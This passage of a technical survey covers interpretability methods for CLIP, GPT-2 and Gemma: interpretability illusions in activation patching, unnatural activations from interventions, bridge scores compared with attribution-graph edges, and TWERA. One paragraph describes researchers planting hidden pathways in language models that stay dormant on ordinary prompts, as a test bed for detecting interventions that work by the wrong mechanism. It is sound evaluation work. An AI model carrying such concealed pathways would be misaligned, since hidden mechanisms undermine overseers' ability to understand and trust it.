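They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to pick the right one of two names. They trained one direction inside an MLP layer and another in the token's full vector. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. For the full vector, the ignored part is what three important attention heads do not read.

| Location | Learned direction | Direction without its ignored part | Whole activation |
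|---|---|---|---|
| inside the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| token's full vector | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, and copying the whole activation has a small opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the full vector passes both tests.

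In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks distribute information. They also show that the test can reject a genuine direction. When they removed the ignored part from the direction of the third hidden value in the small network, the output after the swap was 1.8 instead of 5.

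That number holds only if the shortened direction is not rescaled to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the genuine direction and the illusory one. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's result. Either way, the test fails to identify the illusory direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the two directions artificial here, because rotating the hidden values can swap their roles.

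The GPT-2 result is more convincing because the layer as a whole doesn't have the effect. Wu and colleagues object that swapping the learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a few components with effects of this size could change the answer together. Whoever is right about the name, researchers testing image and text features should report both the effect of copying the feature and the effect of copying the whole activation.

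### Right answers from unnatural activations

An intervention is also misleading if it puts the model into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that several common methods produce such states, including learned swaps and reconstructions from sparse autoencoders. Even mixing two natural activations can do this. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

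Grant and colleagues call the change harmless if it does not affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways the model does not normally use. For example, removing a feature from a CLIP embedding changes the embedding's length, but length alone does not affect which caption ranks first. In LLaVA, an unusual patch vector passes through many more layers, and the difference may affect what they compute.

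In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether interventions can be rejected simply for moving activations too far from natural ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before. By switching the pathways off after an intervention, Liu and Chen could check whether it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

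On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying interventions that worked through a planted pathway, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46. Those interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others were.

Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They restricted each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

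The planted pathways are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for learned swaps that could not use the genuine direction. Keeping later neurons within their normal range could also serve as a control for swaps in the language network of a vision-language model.

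### Predicting the size of an effect

Many wrong explanations can predict the direction of an effect, as with the Earth features in Gemma. Far fewer can predict its size, the sizes of the effects of 50 other features, and which of those features will have no effect. Correct predictions of this kind are the strongest of the four forms of evidence, if the researcher makes them before running the experiment and derives them from the proposed explanation rather than from the results of earlier interventions.

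Correctly predicting the effect of a change to a dual encoder's output is not evidence for a causal claim, because the dot product guarantees the result. The test has to change something whose effect isn't guaranteed, such as the photograph, an inner layer of the encoder, or a language model's image tokens. For an attribution graph, one could remove 50 features one at a time from the unmodified model and compare the measured changes with those the graph predicts.

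The graph's predictions should also be more accurate than those of a simple rule, such as "stronger features have larger effects". For example, a graph might predict that removing each of three equally strong features will lower an output by 0.4, 0.2 and 0, respectively. If the measured drops are 0.35, 0.22 and 0.01, the graph accounts for differences that feature strength alone does not. If all three drops are about 0.2, the graph predicts the average correctly but not the differences between features. Mismatched prompts, for which the graph predicts no effect, can help identify edits that disrupt the model generally.

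A graph's edges are only approximate for large edits, so testing edits of several sizes is useful. The measured effects should approach the predicted ones as the edits get smaller.

### A test for one pair of features

CLIP's text feature for bananas and its image feature for bananas on a table are a good pair to test fully. Papadimitriou and colleagues present such connected pairs as bridges that hold the joint space together. The test should establish whether these two features are largely why CLIP scores captions about bananas higher than captions about apples for photographs of bananas on tables.

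1. Choose the dictionary, the pair and all thresholds in advance. Collect several hundred new photographs of bananas on tables, and edit a copy of each to show apples instead. Write two captions for each photograph that differ only in the words "bananas" and "apples".
2. Measure the banana caption's lead over the apple caption on the original embeddings. Subtract the image feature and measure the lead again. Repeat this with other features that are active on the same photographs at similar strengths, and with random directions of the same length.
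3. Work out how much of the loss comes from the text feature for bananas, and how much from the rest of the caption's embedding.
4. Copy the image feature's value from the banana version into the apple version. Compare the result with copying the whole embedding. Swaps between two banana photographs with equal values should change nothing.
5. Inside the image network, copy the activations of the patches that show the bananas into the run on the apple version, and check that the image feature becomes active. Then do the same with patches that show only the table.
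6. Repeat the test with dictionaries trained from other seeds, using the most similar pair in each.

Step 3 is specific to the bridge. With $y_b$ and $y_a$ for the embeddings of the banana and apple captions, and $z_{j,b}$ and $z_{j,a}$ for the strengths of the text feature in each, the pair's share of the loss is

$$\text{share} = \frac{(z_{j,b} - z_{j,a})\,(d_i\cdot d_j)}{d_i\cdot(y_b - y_a)}$$

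In an invented example, the banana caption leads by 0.06. The image feature has a strength of 0.25, and its direction has a dot product of 0.16 with the difference between the captions, so removing the feature reduces the lead by 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. The text feature has a strength of 0.30 in the banana caption and 0 in the other, and the cosine between the two features' directions is 0.4. The text feature therefore contributes 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the 0.16, which makes the pair's share 75%. Suppose the apple caption leads by 0.02 for the apple version of the image, which has none of the image feature. Copying the feature into that version adds 0.04 and puts the banana caption ahead by 0.02. Copying the whole embedding would change the lead by 0.08, so the feature accounts for half of the difference between the versions.

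These numbers would support the claim, although a dictionary with a shared banana feature could explain them equally well. The claim fails unless removing the image feature reduces the lead more than 95% of the control removals do. It also fails if the pair's share is below one half, even if the image feature matters a lot, because most of the effect then depends on other text features or on the part of the caption the dictionary missed. If the patches showing only the table activate the image feature as strongly as those showing the bananas, the label was also wrong.

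## How co-activation matrices relate to circuits

A bridge score and a circuit edge both multiply activations by a product of feature directions, so it is easy to mistake a table of bridge scores for a wiring diagram. For image feature i and text feature j, the bridge score that Papadimitriou and colleagues define is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

and the edge from feature s to feature t in an attribution graph, in the form that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses for Gemma, is

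$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; f_{dec}^{(s)\top}\, J_{s\to t}\, f_{enc}^{(t)}$$

| | Bridge score | Circuit edge |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | average over matching image-text pairs | one prompt |
| activations | both features | source feature only |
| directions | what each feature adds to the reconstruction | what the source adds, and what activates the target |
| network between the features | none | J, with attention patterns frozen |
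| order | none | from an earlier layer to a later one |

The biggest difference is J, the matrix that describes how the network transforms a vector between the two features. Only some kinds of model contain anything that corresponds to J.

### Image and text features in a dual encoder meet only at the end

In a dual encoder, the embedding x depends only on the image and the embedding y only on the caption. The strength $z_i$ of an image feature is computed from x, and the strength $z_j$ of a text feature from y. Changing $z_i$ therefore can't change $z_j$:

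$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial z_i} = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad A_{i\to j} = 0$$

No image feature affects any text feature, or vice versa, whatever their bridge score. For example, doubling the banana feature in a photograph's embedding doesn't change the banana feature in the caption's embedding. The two encoders influenced each other only during training, through the loss, which may be why the two banana directions are similar.

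The features do have edges to the similarity score s = x · y. If the caption stays fixed, the edge from image feature i equals the drop in the score from removing that feature. Splitting y into its active features and a remainder r gives

$$A_{i\to s} = z_i\,(d_i\cdot y) = \sum_j z_i z_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j) + z_i\,(d_i\cdot r)$$

Each term in the sum is a bridge score before averaging. The bridge matrix therefore splits each edge of the last step among the text features and averages the results over matching pairs. In the dogs-and-cars example, the edge from the dog image feature to the score is 0.6 with a dog caption and 0 with a car caption. The matrix contains 0.3 because only half of the matching pairs show dogs.

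Everything that turns pixels into $z_i$ or words into $z_j$ happens earlier, in two circuits that share no component. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, use this separation to trace the score back to the inputs. With g for the image encoder and h for the text encoder, they choose an uninformative image $r_a$ (all black) and an uninformative text $r_b$ (padding tokens), and start from

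$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b) = \big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big)$$

where f is the similarity score. They then attribute the first bracket to parts of the image and the second to parts of the caption, using gradients averaged along a straight line from the uninformative input to the real one. Multiplying the two gives a number for every combination of an image patch and a word. Moeller and colleagues point out that this step requires the two encoders to be strictly independent. Methods that attribute a prediction to single inputs don't apply here because, as *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) explains, the similarity comes from interactions between the two inputs.

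The four-term expression is closely related to the corrected bridge matrix. An offset shared by every image, including the black one, cancels in the first bracket, just as the always-on pair drops out of the covariance table. Replacing $g(r_a)$ and $h(r_b)$ with the average image and text embeddings would make the expression's mean over matching pairs exactly equal to the matching margin.

Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models match objects in a caption to the right regions of the image and lower the score for mismatches, but how well they do this varies greatly between types of object. The bridge matrix can't show these differences because it gives the same scores to two image features with the same strengths and directions, even if one responds to the object and the other to its usual background.

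### In a generative model, the path runs through attention

A generative model has paths from image features to text features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) writes J as a sum over all paths between features in a language model. At each layer, a path either stays at the same token, which leaves the vector unchanged, or moves to another token through an attention head. The head multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix $M_h$ and by the attention weight α, which depends on the prompt.

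If source and target are at the same token, one path stays there throughout and contributes

$$a_s\,\big(f_{dec}^{(s)}\cdot f_{enc}^{(t)}\big)$$

Only this term contains a plain dot product of feature directions. Even this dot product compares the direction the source feature adds with the direction that activates the target feature, whereas the cosine matrix compares the directions the two features add.

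If the source is at an image token and the target at a word token, every path includes at least one attention step. The simplest term is then

$$a_s\,\alpha\; f_{dec}^{(s)\top} M_h\, f_{enc}^{(t)}$$

so a direct edge from a picture to a word contains no plain dot product at all. The cosine between the two directions is informative only if the heads in between roughly preserve directions, which researchers would have to measure.

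Suppose a feature for "red" is active at strength 4 on an image token and adds the direction (1, 0). The question is "What colour is the ball?", and one attention head connects the image token to the last word with a weight of 0.5. The head's matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 2) and (0, 1) into zero. Two features at the last word could receive the result.

| Direction that activates the target | Cosine with "red" | Edge from "red" |
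|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Choosing the target by cosine gives the wrong one. If each target also adds the direction that activates it, the first pair has a bridge score of zero, no matter how often its two features are active together. If the question were about the ball's size and the attention weight fell to 0.05, the edge of 4 would shrink to 0.4, even with the same photograph and feature directions.

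To see how common such cases are in Gemma, researchers could take several thousand pairs of image-token and word-token features from its attribution graphs and plot each pair's cosine similarity against its virtual weight.

### A high bridge score without a circuit

The opposite error arises when something outside the model makes two features active together. Suppose people look at photographs and type requests for a generative model, "Describe the dog" for dogs and "Describe the car" for cars. The model has one dog feature that is active on image tokens and another on the word "dog". Half of the photographs show dogs, and the two features' directions have a cosine of 0.6. These are the same numbers as in the dogs-and-cars example, so the bridge score is again 0.3 and the covariance version is 0.15.

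Now suppose a researcher swaps the pictures but keeps the requests.

| Picture | Request | Image "dog" | Text "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | Describe the dog | 1 | 1 |
| car | Describe the car | 0 | 0 |
| car | Describe the dog | 0 | 1 |
| dog | Describe the car | 1 | 0 |

In this invented model, each feature depends only on its own input. The features are active together in the original data because a person saw the dog and wrote the word. Replacing co-activation with covariance doesn't help, because the correlation is real.

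The False Visual Grounding control that Damianos and colleagues ran on Gemma could be extended to test for this. Their photographs were unrelated to the questions, so co-activation was probably low as well. A harder case would pair the question "What is the capital of France?" with a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. Image and text features for Paris would probably both be active, but the model could still answer from the words alone. If the graph showed little connection despite the high co-activation, it would be detecting something the matrix can't.

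### Global weights in language models

Ameisen and colleagues also combined co-activation with products of directions, for a different purpose. They studied text-only models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and wanted a map of connections that holds for all prompts. Their cross-layer transcoder differs from the transcoders described earlier in that a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The virtual weight from source i to target j is

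$$V_{ij} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{dec}^{i,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{j} \Big\rangle$$

The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target, so it includes everything the source writes before the target reads it. This virtual weight leaves out attention, so it is the same for every prompt.

Interference is a problem because superposition makes most feature directions overlap a little, so some pairs of features have a large virtual weight between them although they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked 1,000 features for co-activation on about 150 million tokens and found that even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. They caution that the sample may have missed the tokens on which those connections matter.

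To filter out unused connections, they multiply V by co-activation statistics. Their two versions are the expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted form (TWERA):

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

ERA counts how strongly the source feature activates only on tokens where the target feature is active. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because features often respond weakly to unrelated things.

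Suppose the target feature makes the model name a game and is active at strength 2 on 1% of tokens, so $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ = 0.02. A source feature for talk about sport is active at strength 3 on half of those tokens, and the virtual weight between the two features is 0.4. Then $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]$ = 0.005 × 2 × 3 = 0.03, and TWERA is (0.03/0.02) × 0.4 = 0.6. The table lists three more invented sources.

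| Source | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| talk about sport | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| tax forms, never active with the target | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| always on, at strength 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| suppresses the target completely | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show the method working as intended. For a real feature of this kind in the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

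The last two rows illustrate limits that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values, so co-activation can largely determine the ranking rather than just remove interference. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active with it. Since V covers only paths that stay at one token, TWERA would miss every direct edge from an image token to a word token.

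They had more success when they restricted the map to one subject instead of using co-activation. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems, most virtual weights were interpretable. Restricting a map of image features to photographs of fruit might also make it easier to read, although it still wouldn't include attention.

### What carries over to the bridge matrix

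TWERA and the bridge score both multiply $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ by a product of directions, which filters out pairs of features that are never active together. In a language model, a positive connection between such features doesn't affect the output, so nothing is lost by removing it. In a dual encoder such as CLIP, the filtering discards part of the matching margin, because the cosine between an image feature for dogs and a text feature for cars still affects that margin, as discussed under the first view.

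Dividing by the target's mean strength, as TWERA does, would help with rare subjects. The yak bridge from the first view had a bridge score of 0.00006, against 0.3 for dogs, only because yaks are rare. If the text features have strength 1 when active, this division raises both scores to 0.6. The always-on pair would still get 0.5, so the covariance correction is still needed. With both changes, the yak pair scores about 0.6, the dog pair 0.3 and the always-on pair 0.

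### Using the matrix to choose which circuits to trace

The bridge matrix has too many entries to investigate one by one. Researchers could use the covariance version to pick perhaps 50 feature pairs, along with 50 control pairs whose features have similar strengths but contribute almost nothing to the margin. They could then trace both features in each pair back through their encoders and test the resulting circuits.

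Tracing requires transcoders for the MLPs of both encoders. The target of the image-side graph is the score that the sparse autoencoder gives feature i, so each path should end at column i of its encoder weights W instead of the dictionary direction $d_i$. The text side works the same way. The two graphs never join, but they can be combined. If s is an earlier feature in the image encoder and t an earlier one in the text encoder, their joint contribution to the similarity score through the pair is

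$$A_{s\to i}\,(d_i\cdot d_j)\,A_{t\to j}$$

The banana pair from the previous section has strengths of 0.25 and 0.30 and a cosine of 0.4, so it contributes 0.03 to the score. If a feature for curved yellow shapes supplies 0.15 of the 0.25, and a feature for the word "bananas" supplies 0.27 of the 0.30, together they account for 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.0162, or 54% of the pair's contribution. Like any attribution edge, this number is exact only while attention and normalisation stay frozen.

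The researchers would then remove the yellow-shape feature inside the unmodified image encoder and compare the drop in the score with the predicted drop. Ameisen and colleagues note that direct edges are nearly certain to pass this test if attention stays frozen, because the edge already measures that linear effect. The informative predictions are about indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second and the second changes a third. On 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in their graphs and the effect on the second feature of deleting the first. The graphs also predicted effects on the output better than feature strength did, though accuracy fell as the number of layers between the edit and the measurement grew.

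A limited search in October 2026 found no study that combines a bridge matrix with circuit tracing in both encoders. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest on the image side. The researchers trained transcoders for a CLIP image encoder and traced how it recognises abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire, but they didn't trace the text encoder.

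Researchers ranked paths by how much they contribute to the correct label, then added noise to the features on the strongest ones. Disturbing half of the total flow at the third of four noise levels cut the probability of the correct label to about a seventh. The same noise on random features had effects several orders of magnitude smaller. This is good evidence that the paths matter, but weaker evidence that the features' labels are accurate, because the method can label a feature "fire" only on icons that an AI model has marked as containing fire. The labels along a path will therefore usually suit the picture.

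Ding and colleagues also tested whether co-occurrence predicts circuits. For each abstract concept, they compared how important each concrete concept is in its circuit with how strongly the two words are associated in CLIP's training captions. The average rank correlation was only about 0.07, and they conclude that the circuits are largely independent of caption statistics. That conclusion may be too strong, because 14% of concepts in their largest comparison passed an uncorrected 5% significance test, almost three times the share expected by chance, and errors in the labels would make any real relationship look weaker. Their measure also compares words with words, whereas a bridge matrix compares image features with text features. Still, the low correlation is a reason not to use co-occurrence to guess what is inside an encoder.

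Their icons also show why it is useful to trace the circuit after the matrix has identified a pair. When an icon consisted mainly of the written label, the circuit went from simple visual features to text features, which was very different from the circuits for purely pictorial icons. An image feature for "sale" could therefore have a high bridge score because CLIP recognises shops with discounts, or because it recognises the word on a sign. Covering the sign in the photographs would distinguish these explanations.

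For a generative model, the shortlist would have to come from something other than cosines. One option is to average the attribution edges over many pictures and questions, which keeps the attention steps that virtual weights leave out. These averages would still not explain why a head attends to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph traces the answer "B" to the token for option B but doesn't show why the model chose that option. If a vision-language model were asked for the colour of the ball on the left, its graph might similarly show a clear edge from the left ball to "red" but not how the model found the left ball.
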